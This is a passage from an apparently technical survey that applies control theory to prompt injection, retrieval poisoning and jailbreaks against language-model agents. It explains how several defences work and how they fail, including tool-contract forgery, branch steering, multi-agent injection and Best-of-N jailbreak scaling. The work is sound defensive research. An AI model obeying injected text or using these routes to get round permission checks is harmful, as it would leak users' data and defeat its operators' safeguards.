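Suppose that 1 in 1,000 log entries makes the model set the dial wrong by 1. An attacker with a copy of the model can find such an entry by trying about 1,000 random entries on average, or fewer with a good search method. If the attacker plants that entry in the real log and the model responds to it the same way each time, every call that includes it produces the error. The dial then pushes by 2 at every step, and a room that starts on target in calm weather is more than 6 off target at the fifth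 step and approaches 10. The 1 in 1,000 rate describes ordinary entries, so it doesn't apply to an entry chosen because it causes the error.

One could instead require the limit β to hold separately for every possible input. Even the attacker's best text would then cause a large error with probability at most β per call. But proving this would require a statement about every text the model might read, a problem that length limits and filters have so far failed to solve.

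The errors also stop being independent. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025) points out that a successful attack can persist in an agent's conversation history and spread to later interactions and to other agents. A single planted text can therefore corrupt many successive calls. Du and Chan regard a filter between the model and the machinery as indispensable because adversarial inputs can steer the model's outputs.

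*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) presents a broader theory of agents in control loops but leaves the same gap. It models agents that can change a controller's parameters, switch tools, rearrange their own workflow and revise their goals. It derives limits on how fast an agent can make these changes and how long its decisions can take if the system is to stay stable. The paper represents a message in ordinary language as its intended content plus a term for ambiguity, but sets that term to zero and leaves it for future work. A theory of hostile text would have to bound that term.

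### Barriers inside the model

Other researchers apply control methods to the generation of text itself. They use a barrier function, a score that stays positive while the system is safe. A filter changes the system's input just enough to keep the score from falling below zero.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier* Lyapunov Control, treat the passage of text through a model's layers as motion over time. A classifier rates the toxicity of the last token's vector, and the filter influences that vector by adjusting the vector of the first token. The safety score h is the toxicity threshold minus the classifier's rating. An earlier filter kept h above zero but allowed it to come arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues add a penalty,

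V(h) = ln(h / (h − m)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards a chosen margin m. They prove that h then never falls below its starting value or a chosen target level, whichever is lower.

Their proof also gives a disturbance budget. With the settings of their simulation, the formula reduces to

budget = (fastest recovery the filter demands) / (largest gain from the disturbance to the safety condition).

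For a margin of 0.1 and a target of 0.3, the top line is about 0.117. If the gain were 2, the filter could keep h above the margin under disturbances of up to about 0.058, provided h starts high enough.

The disturbance in this theorem is an error in the filter's adjustment to the first token. An attacker's prompt is represented separately, as the state from which generation starts. The guarantee covers only prompts for which h starts above the margin and is not falling towards it too fast. A service could test this condition before generating anything and refuse prompts that fail it. An attacker would then look for harmful text that the classifier rates as harmless, since the theorem concerns only the classifier's rating.

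The theorem also assumes that the filter adjusts the first token continuously and can do so by any amount. Singh and colleagues simulated a model with two tokens and one attention head. Without disturbances, 1.3 percent of 150 runs breached the margin and none crossed the toxicity threshold. The breaches probably occurred because the program updated the filter only at intervals. With adversarial disturbances of up to 0.1, 42 percent breached the margin and 18 percent crossed the threshold, compared with 55 percent for the earlier filter. The new filter's adjustments were about 56 times as large. Singh and colleagues say the guarantee is about an idealized model and write that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models".

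### A guardrail that plans a recovery

The barrier method uses a toxicity rating to judge text, but an agent's harm usually comes from the consequences of its actions. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, judge actions by those consequences. They also object to guardrails that only block actions, because an agent can cause a crash by refusing to steer a fast car towards safety.

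Their guardrail, ReGuard, estimates how close the system will come to failure if the agent does its best to avoid it from now on:

V(state) = max over policies of (min over time of the distance to failure).

If V is negative, no policy can prevent failure. ReGuard checks each action the agent proposes and, if the action would lead to a state where V is negative, replaces it with one from a recovery policy. The states where V is at least zero correspond to the invariant set in control theory.

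The guardrail has to look more than one step ahead. Suppose a shopping cart is well over a $50 budget and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Removing a cheap item lowers the total, but it may use up a removal the agent needed for an expensive one. A monitor that checks only one step ahead registers an improvement, even if the agent can no longer get under the budget.

Pandya and colleagues trained a language model with one billion parameters as the guardrail, using simulated outcomes. They tested it in three settings, the third with two kinds of simulated driver:

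| Setting | Comparison | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car from a written description of the road | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 77.3% |
| Keeping a shopping cart under $50 | The same small model before training | 5 of 8 carts | 7 of 8 carts |
| Advising a driver | The driver alone | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| Advising a driver who heeds only urgent advice | The driver alone | 26.4% | 41.6% |

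These are large improvements but far from a guarantee, since ReGuard still failed in 18.8 percent of the steering runs. It also overestimated its ability to recover, recognising only 56 percent of the actions after which its recovery policy could not save the car. On the shopping task, GPT-4o did equally well without special training. In the advice tests, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so those tests mainly measured whether its wording persuaded the driver.

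The steering tests showed the value of training the monitor and the recovery policy together. Pandya and colleagues combined a monitor that predicted only the next step with a recovery policy that worked well when it drove all the time. The combination barely raised the success rate, because the monitor triggered the recovery policy too late.

None of the settings included an attacker. ReGuard reads the same written description as the agent, so a web page with false prices could mislead both. Pandya and colleagues mention a stricter formulation in which the guardrail must be safe in every situation consistent with what it has observed, but they leave it to earlier work in control theory. Their method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which is easier to build for a shopping cart than for an office worker's mailbox.

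### An opponent with a finite list of moves

*Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about an intelligent opponent. Its agent defends a company's computer network by choosing settings for the software that detects and responds to attacks on individual machines. The agent's language model consults conventional programs that calculate the best reply to an attacker and update estimates of what the attacker has done. The model must then choose its action from a finite catalogue, and the software that connects the model to its tools enforces this rule.

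The proof establishes input-to-state stability when the disturbance is an intelligent opponent. It uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its desired condition and must shrink over time, apart from a term that depends on the disturbance. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the proof. The result extends to any controller and any opponent whose moves come from the catalogues.

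A finite catalogue of moves helps because, if each move has a finite effect, engineers can identify the worst one. If the heater's dial has five positions, an engineer can calculate the effect of each and design for the largest. Control engineers do a similar calculation when one machine in a group turns hostile. *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (2021) computes the strongest action a hostile member can take against the safety condition, given the limits on its inputs, and checks whether the others can compensate.

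The catalogue of defences also protects against a hijacked model. If hidden instructions take over the language model, it can still choose only catalogued actions, and the stability proof covers every controller that does so. The defence may still become much worse, because stability only limits how far the system moves for a disturbance of a given size. In the experiments, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller, the attacker's expected gain was 59 percent lower than with a simple fixed strategy, and the result was the same in all 40 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, showed a mild version of the problem: it settled on worse defences but never left the catalogue.

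The catalogue of attacks has weaker support. Prinos and colleagues checked their claims on 282 attack graphs from real companies, and the claims held by a wide margin. But an attack graph maps only the known routes by which an intruder can move from one machine to another. Software can restrict the defender to its list, while an intruder can use a flaw that no one has mapped yet.

### Checking a bound while the system runs

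When a bound might be wrong, an engineer can test it during operation. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tested a bound this way on a quadrotor drone while it learned to fly up and down without hitting the floor.

The quadrotor's disturbance was any vertical acceleration that its model did not predict. If thrust and gravity should have cancelled out but the quadrotor accelerated downwards at 2.5 metres per second squared, the disturbance was −2.5. Fisac and colleagues assumed a bound of 2 in either direction and computed the states from which a safe controller could avoid the floor and ceiling under any disturbance in that range. Inside this region, the learning program could issue any command.

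As new measurements arrived, the system updated the probability that the disturbance at the quadrotor's current height and speed was within the bound. If this probability fell below a threshold, the safe controller took over, even when the quadrotor was well inside the region originally calculated to be safe.

About 45 seconds into one flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the ground, a disturbance their model did not include. The airflow was stronger near the floor. Without the check, the quadrotor flew into the airflow and hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch, climbed away and avoided the area for the rest of the flight.

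In another flight, the check also caught a bound learned from too little data. The quadrotor had replaced its cautious initial bound with one based on ten seconds of measurements, which was too narrow. The measured disturbances kept approaching the edge of the new bound, so the safe controller kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a better estimate was ready.

The version of the check used in flight gives a guarantee only about the current state, not the whole flight. It worked partly because the disturbance changed gradually from place to place, as the proofs assume, so the quadrotor could detect the edge of the airflow and turn back before it reached the strongest part.

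### What a check for hostile text could measure

For a language model, an operator would measure the error in Du and Chan's equation. That requires the ideal value, and an operator who could always calculate it would not need the model.

In a physical system, the operator can measure the consequences instead. Suppose the room is at x = 1 in calm weather, and hostile text makes the model set the dial wrong by 1. The room goes to 2.8. From the thermometer reading, the operator can calculate that the push was 2, when the bound allows only 0.2, and can return the dial to a safe setting long before the room reaches 6.

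An attacker who knows about this alarm will stay below its threshold. *Risk-based Security Measure Allocation Against Injection Attacks on Actuators* (2023) models an attacker who causes as much disruption as possible while keeping the detector's signal under its threshold. In the room, that attacker can push by 0.2 at every step and shift the temperature by one degree. The alarm threshold therefore bounds attackers too, as long as the room can withstand the first large push and has a safe setting to return to.

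Agents that work with text often have no early warning of a failure and no way to reverse it. If an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, there may be no sign of trouble until the file has gone, and no setting can bring it back. The action itself doesn't reveal the attack either, because the user might have asked the agent to send that file to a new address.

The quadrotor also had reliable measurements of its own state, from motion-capture cameras that the fan could not influence. An agent learns about the world largely through text that an attacker may have written. According to Schneier on Security, the observation layer "lacks authentication and integrity". Attacks through text also come without gradual warning, because one changed word can reverse what a model does. A hundred harmless web pages therefore provide little evidence about the next one.

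Operators could try to measure how unusual the text is, but Chen and colleagues tested a filter for improbable text and found that it gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew about it. MELON, which compares an agent's actions with and without the user's request, is closer to the quadrotor's check, but it also failed against Nasr and colleagues' search attack.

An operator can still reliably observe the action that an agent proposes before any harm occurs. Software can compare the tool, recipient and amount of money in that action with permissions that the user set before the agent read any outside text. This comparison limits what hostile text can make the agent do, although it does not detect the text.

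## Limiting what an attacker can touch in an agent's environment

A permission check limits what an attacker's text can make an agent do, but not what text the attacker can write. Control engineers have taken a similar approach to sensors. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) object that robust control treats disturbances as natural and bounded, while an attacker's disturbances need not be either. They let a corrupt sensor report any value and limit only the number of corrupt sensors.

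### Five thermometers

Suppose five thermometers measure how far the heated room is from its target temperature, and the true value is 2 degrees. An attacker controls two of them and makes both report 40, so the readings are 2, 2, 2, 40 and 40. The average is 17.2, and the attacker can raise it as high as they like by reporting larger numbers. But an engineer who knows that at most two thermometers are corrupt can still tell that the true value is 2, however large the false readings are, because any other value would mean that at least three thermometers were wrong.

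If the attacker controls three of the five thermometers, the readings might be 2, 2, 40, 40 and 40. These readings fit both a room at 2 with three corrupt thermometers and a room at 40 with two. With four thermometers, two corrupt ones can produce a tie. Correct estimation therefore requires fewer than half of the sensors to be corrupt. For almost all linear systems with p sensors, Fawzi and colleagues prove that the largest number of corrupt sensors an engineer can tolerate is p/2 − 1, rounded up, which gives two for five sensors and three for seven.

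A system can tolerate q corrupt sensors exactly when any two different starting states eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If the readings differ on only 2q sensors or fewer, an attacker can hide which state is the true one, because the readings would fit either state with a different set of up to q sensors corrupted. For example, if only three of a plant's five sensors ever react to a change in pressure, the engineer can tolerate just one corrupt sensor.

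Real thermometers also have small errors. If the three uncorrupted ones are accurate to within 0.3 degrees, so is the median of the five readings, whatever the two corrupted ones show. Taking the median therefore turns an attack of unlimited size into a bounded disturbance.

Fawzi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which is reasonable if breaking into a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. Their best method searches for the smallest set of corrupt sensors that would explain the readings. This search is easy with five sensors, but with 100 sensors there are about 10^29 possible sets of 49. Their faster method may tolerate fewer corrupt sensors.

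*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work on systems in which only a few components are active at once. Some of this work no longer assumes that the same components stay active. If at most s unknown inputs act at each step, an engineer can sometimes identify them, even when the active inputs change between steps and there are more inputs than measurements. The conditions again involve 2s, because two rival explanations can each use s inputs. Recovery, when possible, takes a finite number of steps, but nobody has found a practical way to bound that number. An operator may therefore know that they will eventually be able to identify an attack from the readings, but not whether they can do so in time.

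The limit on corrupt sensors is credible when an attacker has to break into each one separately. If all five thermometers share a password or a network cable, a single break-in corrupts all of them. The limit therefore depends on the number of independent ways to break in, which may be smaller than the number of devices.

### One hostile passage in ten

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search the web or a document collection and give the passages they find to a language model before answering. The passages are like sensors, since each one provides information about the world and an attacker may have written some of them. An ordinary RAG system puts them all into one prompt, so one hostile passage can change how the model treats the rest.

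*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG, which gives the model one passage at a time and then combines the answers. A hostile passage can change only the answer the model gives from that passage. This holds even if the attacker writes anything in the passage, chooses its place in the ranking and knows every detail of the defence.

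RobustRAG answers multiple-choice questions by counting one vote per passage. Suppose a search returns ten passages and the attacker inserts one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage. If the nine remaining honest passages give six votes to Everest and three to K2, the hostile passage can raise K2 only to four, and Everest still wins. If they split five to four, it can produce a tie, and the proof fails. The proof holds only when the winner's lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of hostile passages.

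Voting works badly for free-form answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" count as different. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts how many answers contain each keyword. With the usual settings and ten answers, it keeps a keyword if at least two answers contain it. A hostile passage that names Mount Fuji adds only one count, so "Fuji" is dropped. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passages. The attacker can still decide whether a keyword is kept if exactly one honest answer contains it. To certify a question, a program tries every combination of such keywords and keeps the worst final answer. It gives up if there are more than 15 such keywords, which would mean over 32,768 combinations.

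The threshold falls when few passages yield an answer. With four honest answers and one hostile one, a word needs a count of only one to meet the threshold, so the attacker can insert any word. The printed certification procedure lists only words from honest answers, so it would miss this case unless the code treats it as a failure.

The table gives results for two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, when one passage in ten is hostile. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that RobustRAG is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the hostile passage contains.

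| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 53–62% | 26–36% |

Each test used 100 questions, so chance could shift a figure by up to about nine points. In tests with actual attacks on short-answer questions, the attacker's chosen answer appeared up to 97 percent of the time in the ordinary system and at most 15 percent in RobustRAG. Certified accuracy fell as the number of hostile passages rose, reaching zero when five of the ten passages were hostile.

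Computing a certificate requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest. Researchers have both for a test set, but operators of a live service lack them, so they cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a particular answer. The method also suits only questions whose answer appears in a single passage. For example, if the founding dates of two universities appear on different pages, no single passage shows which university is older.

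### What keeps the number of hostile pages small

Xiang and colleagues trust the search engine to keep the number of hostile passages small, since an attacker is unlikely to control every top-ranked site. This is a good reason not to expect all ten of ten retrieved pages to be hostile, but a weaker reason not to expect two. A certificate that covers one hostile page does not cover two.

On the open web, one person can publish many pages. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who repeats the terms of a scientific question on a web page and adds misleading text. The page may enter the top results and displace legitimate evidence, even though the attacker has no access to the search system. *ShieldRAG* (2026) assumes the attacker can plant N documents for each question and describes open or weakly governed collections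 as a realistic target. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also allows for many malicious passages, which might arrive through Wikipedia or companies that resell other people's content.

A service could accept at most one passage from each publisher, so that the limit applies to publishers instead of pages. But an attacker can register ten domains cheaply, and ten honest news sites may repeat the same mistaken press release. The limit is easier to enforce in a company's own archive. If only staff can add documents, the software records who added each one, and the service uses at most one passage per person, then an outsider who steals one account controls only one of the passages the service uses.

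*PRA-RAG* proposes a provably robust method for combining passages that works with subsets of those retrieved. A model that sees several passages at once can give a better answer, but a hostile passage then affects more of the answers. Ten passages form 120 different sets of three. One hostile passage appears in 36 of them, and if two are hostile, 64 sets contain at least one, more than half. ReliabilityRAG, another provable defence, is designed for web search and is cited in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026). *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) instead works at the retrieval stage, before the model reads anything. Xiang and colleagues had left that stage to future work and suggested using it to reduce the number of hostile passages before RobustRAG combines the rest.

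### Fixing the plan before reading the text

An operator has more control over an agent's tools than over the web. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses this control. It lets outside text say anything but restricts the actions that can follow. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and it works roughly as follows:

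1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter runs the program. If a step involves reading outside text, for example to summarise it, a second model does the reading. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return a value.
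3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. If the policy forbids the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user to approve it.

Even if hostile text completely controls the quarantined model, it cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model finished the program without seeing that text. This holds for text of any length or wording.

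*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's original results on the AgentDojo tasks. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

Several related defences also check actions with ordinary software. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), FIDES labels data by how secret and trustworthy it is, Progent sets programmable limits on tool calls, and Conseca generates a policy for each situation.

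### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise Dana's latest email about the budget and send the summary to Bob. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, has the quarantined model summarise it, and sends the result to Bob. Dana's email includes a pasted quote from a supplier, who has hidden instructions in it. The table shows what the hidden instructions could achieve for this request and two variations on it.

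| User's request | What the hidden text attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send a summary to Bob | Send the contracts folder to a stranger | Fails, because no step opens the folder |
| Send a summary to Bob | Send the summary to a stranger | Fails, because Bob's name comes from the user |
| Send a summary to Bob | Put a false price or a malicious link in the summary | Succeeds if the quarantined model obeys |
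| Send the contract to the address in the email | Supply the attacker's address | Depends on the policy |
| Book a room if Dana agrees, otherwise cancel the meeting | Make the agent cancel the meeting | Succeeds if the quarantined model obeys |

The false price may do real damage because Bob receives it from a colleague's account and has little reason to doubt it. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's goals exclude preventing this type of harm.

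The contract example needs a policy as well as a fixed plan, because hostile text supplies one of the values even though the program has the right steps. A policy can forbid the agent from sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it, so the supplier's address would fail the check. Somebody has to write this policy and keep the list of authorised readers correct.

In the last example, the attacker chooses between two actions that the user has already allowed for. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. A program with three such yes-or-no choices has up to eight paths, and a user could check in advance that all eight are acceptable. This set of paths resembles the finite catalogue of moves in Prinos and colleagues' network defence, except that the planning model writes a new catalogue for each request.

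For payments, a policy can limit the total harm an attacker can still cause. Suppose an agent may pay invoices of up to $50 to any supplier. An attacker who gets it to pay a hundred false invoices takes $5,000. If the bank also limits the agent to $500 a day, the loss cannot exceed $500 a day, whatever the agent reads. A total budget is a natural bound here because the bank can count the money. Secrets have no comparable unit, and one permitted email can reveal a password.

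The general argument for these designs is that if one component proposes actions and another rejects every harmful one, the system does no harm even when an attacker controls the first component. The difficulty is defining "harmful" for the second component. Software can check whether an address is on a list, but nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a summary will mislead Bob.

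### An adaptive test of a permission system

Most published evidence for permission-based defences comes from tests against fixed sets of attacks. Such tests had also made defences look strong before Nasr and colleagues defeated them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive test on Progent.

Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. The check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the rules for each request and can loosen them as the agent reads more. The researchers targeted this model by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, hoping the model would change the rules to allow it.

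The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and performed eight tasks in each of three simulated applications. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0% | 0% | 0% |
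| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped. An adaptive attacker can always use the standard attack instead, so the lower average for the adaptive attack does not mean Progent resists adaptive attackers better. An attacker who chose the better of the two for each application would average 4.8 percent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect the agent itself obeyed the instruction less often because their disguise made it less forceful.

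The zeros in the third row do not measure Progent's effect, because the agent ignored the hidden instructions there even without a defence. The test also left out the two attacks most likely to matter. One is an automated search that uses the model's weights, as GCG does. The other reaches the attacker's goal using only actions that the rules permit, so enforcing the rules cannot prevent it. Narisetty and colleagues say their result is consistent with such defences being harder to defeat, but does not establish it.

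### Agents that give instructions to other agents

A fixed plan protects an agent only if the text it treats as the user's request really comes from the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this condition fails when one agent directs others. In their example, an orchestrating agent receives the request "Send a summary of all job applicant info to Julie on Slack." It asks a database agent for the records, summarises them and passes the summary to a notification agent. But an attacker has planted an instruction to email the records to an outside address in the database.

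All three agents use CaMeL. The first two follow their plans because their planning models never read the records. But the orchestrator puts the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model reads the hidden instruction and adds a step that emails the records to the attacker.

The paper proves that this weakness is general. In any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, some request puts outside text into another agent's instructions. The proof assumes that users can ask for any tool and can have one tool's result passed to the next. The paper's solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction part and a data part. The interpreter refuses any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning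 model never reads the data part.

The evaluation used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with five models and 949 attack cases per model. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, which suggests that the attacks were too weak to test it. The argument from multi-CaMeL's design is stronger evidence for it than these results, but that argument depends on the software being correct.

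The current software has a known gap. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the interpreter may still label the variable as trusted, although its value depends on the email. Narisetty and colleagues add that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways an attacker could extract information indirectly, one of which uses deliberately triggered errors.

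Labels can also be wrong from the start. These systems usually treat all user input as trusted, but a user may paste in text from a hostile web page. Narisetty and colleagues think every system they examined underspecifies how to assign these first labels.

### When the tool descriptions are false

Another way to limit actions is to hide dangerous tools from an agent until it needs them. Risk-Aware Causal Gating does this using a description of each tool, called a contract, which states what the tool needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The system works out the most efficient sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the agent only the next tool in that sequence. It shows a risky tool only if that tool is also authorised. Even an agent that obeys every hidden instruction cannot call a tool it has no access to.

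Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, point out that this protection depends on the contracts being true. A contract may come from an outside developer, or an attacker may have altered it. They used simulated tools and an agent that always obeys the attacker to test which false entries matter.

Suppose the user wants a summary of an email and the attacker wants the agent to use the tool for sending email. Marking that tool as low-risk does not help the attacker, because sending an email does not help to produce a summary, so the system never considers the tool. But if the tool's contract falsely states that it can run immediately and produces the summary in one step, the tool becomes the shortest route to the goal. If the risk label is also false, the system shows the tool to the agent. In the test, this combined attack worked for all the main high-risk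 tools, while changing only the risk label or the authorisation requirement never worked.

Iyer and Suresh Babu propose a defence called ContractGuard. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature, compares the important entries with a trusted copy, and checks that each tool's behaviour when it runs matches what its contract declares. In the simulation, they tried every alteration of a contract that their model allows, and none got past the full set of checks. The defence also stopped the attack on six commercial and open AI models.

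The trusted copy must now be correct, so someone has to confirm that its entries were true in the first place. The comparison at run time also cannot undo every effect. In a simulation, the software can discard an effect that the contract did not declare, but if a real tool has secretly sent an email, discarding the record does not bring the email back. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that their model leaves out such irreversible effects.

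### Costs in usefulness

The loss of seven percentage points in CaMeL's original test is at the low end of measured losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured ordinary performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent directs four others. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 points for those two.

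Most failures occurred because the planning model has to finish its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths its program already contains. In some maintenance tasks, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different dates, and the program continued with the wrong data. Developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, but only once per tool.

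These defences also require more computation. In its original test, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or add to the prompt. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45 to 27 percent. RobustRAG added less overhead, taking between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long per question as an ordinary system.

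Some useful tasks require an agent to act on text that an attacker may have written. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to read an email and add any proposed meeting to the calendar. The date, place and guest list then have to come from the email. Current systems ask the user to approve the action, but the researchers warn that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, where users may approve actions without reading them.

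## Bounding the number of attempts or the probability of failure

When nobody can prove that a system behaves safely on every input it might realistically receive, its operator can settle for a weaker guarantee that attacks rarely succeed, or that finding a successful one takes a lot of effort. Unlike a proof about every input in a set, both versions of this guarantee depend on how attackers behave.

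### Two calculations

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^N. That is about 1 percent after 10 attempts, 10 percent after 100 and 63 percent after 1,000. Small chances add up in the same way for the language model that set a heater's dial 1,440 times a day. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 1 percent over 1,000 attempts, the operator has to reduce the chance per attempt to about 1 in 100,000. Otherwise, the operator has to stop the attacker after ten attempts, a limit that works like a total budget in control theory.

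Suppose instead that the operator doesn't know the rate, runs 1,000 random trials, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5 percent when p is 0.3 percent. The operator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most about 0.3 percent. But at a rate of 0.3 percent, the next 1,000 attempts would still have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one failure. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

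The 0.3 percent applies only to the distribution that the operator sampled. As in the heater example, an attacker can search for a rare input that always works instead of sampling at random. Willison (2026) makes this point about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. If those attempts had been random trials, they would have given an upper bound of 0.05 percent on the probability of success, but Willison writes that the result "provides no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

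The attempts also have to differ. Sending the same prompt 1,000 times to a model with no randomness amounts to one attempt, so *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting how many distinct responses the attempts produce.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how the success rate grows with the number of attempts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. For each of 159 harmful requests, their program kept sending new versions with some characters randomly scrambled, capitalised or replaced, until the model gave a harmful answer or the program reached 10,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once in plain form, to 41 percent within 100 altered attempts and to 78 percent within 10,000. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89 percent within 10,000 altered attempts.

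The results roughly followed a power law,

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b).

A curve fitted to the two figures for altered attempts on Claude has a = 3.2 and b = 0.277. It gives a success rate of 62 percent after 1,000 attempts and 93 percent after a million. If every attempt had the same chance of success on every request, a rate of 41 percent after 100 attempts would rise to 99.5 percent after 1,000. The rate grows more slowly than that because the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones.

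Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed power law exists. In Biroli's model, an attempt on a request succeeds with average probability e^(−E), where E is a barrier that varies between requests roughly along a bell curve. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, E has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. The success rate per attempt is about 1.2 percent for a typical request and 0.036 percent for a request two standard deviations harder. After 1,000 attempts, at least one has almost certainly succeeded on the typical request, and the chance of at least one success on the harder request is about 30 percent.

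Extremely hard requests are rare on a bell curve, so as N grows, the share of requests that still resist falls increasingly faster than a power law. A developer who extends a power law from a short test can therefore underestimate how often a patient attacker will succeed. Biroli fitted five parameters to 100 altered versions of each request and predicted the share that would resist 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2 on two models. An earlier statistical model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. However, Biroli's fit used 300 answers to each altered version, or 30,000 per request.

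Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The absolute rates are also unreliable, because when people checked one model's answers, only 14 percent of those that the main automated judge had flagged were harmful. The pattern of growth was similar with a stricter judge.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

The program in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* alters prompts at random and does not use the results of earlier attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested attackers that do. Their benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, has 21 tasks, such as keeping a password secret or deciding whether to accept a research paper. A language model writes hostile text, receives the defender's reply and a score, and tries again for up to 15 rounds. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Three models played both roles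 in 945 contests.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The figures were still rising when the contests ended. The ICML abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher final range, 8.3 to 19.0 percent.

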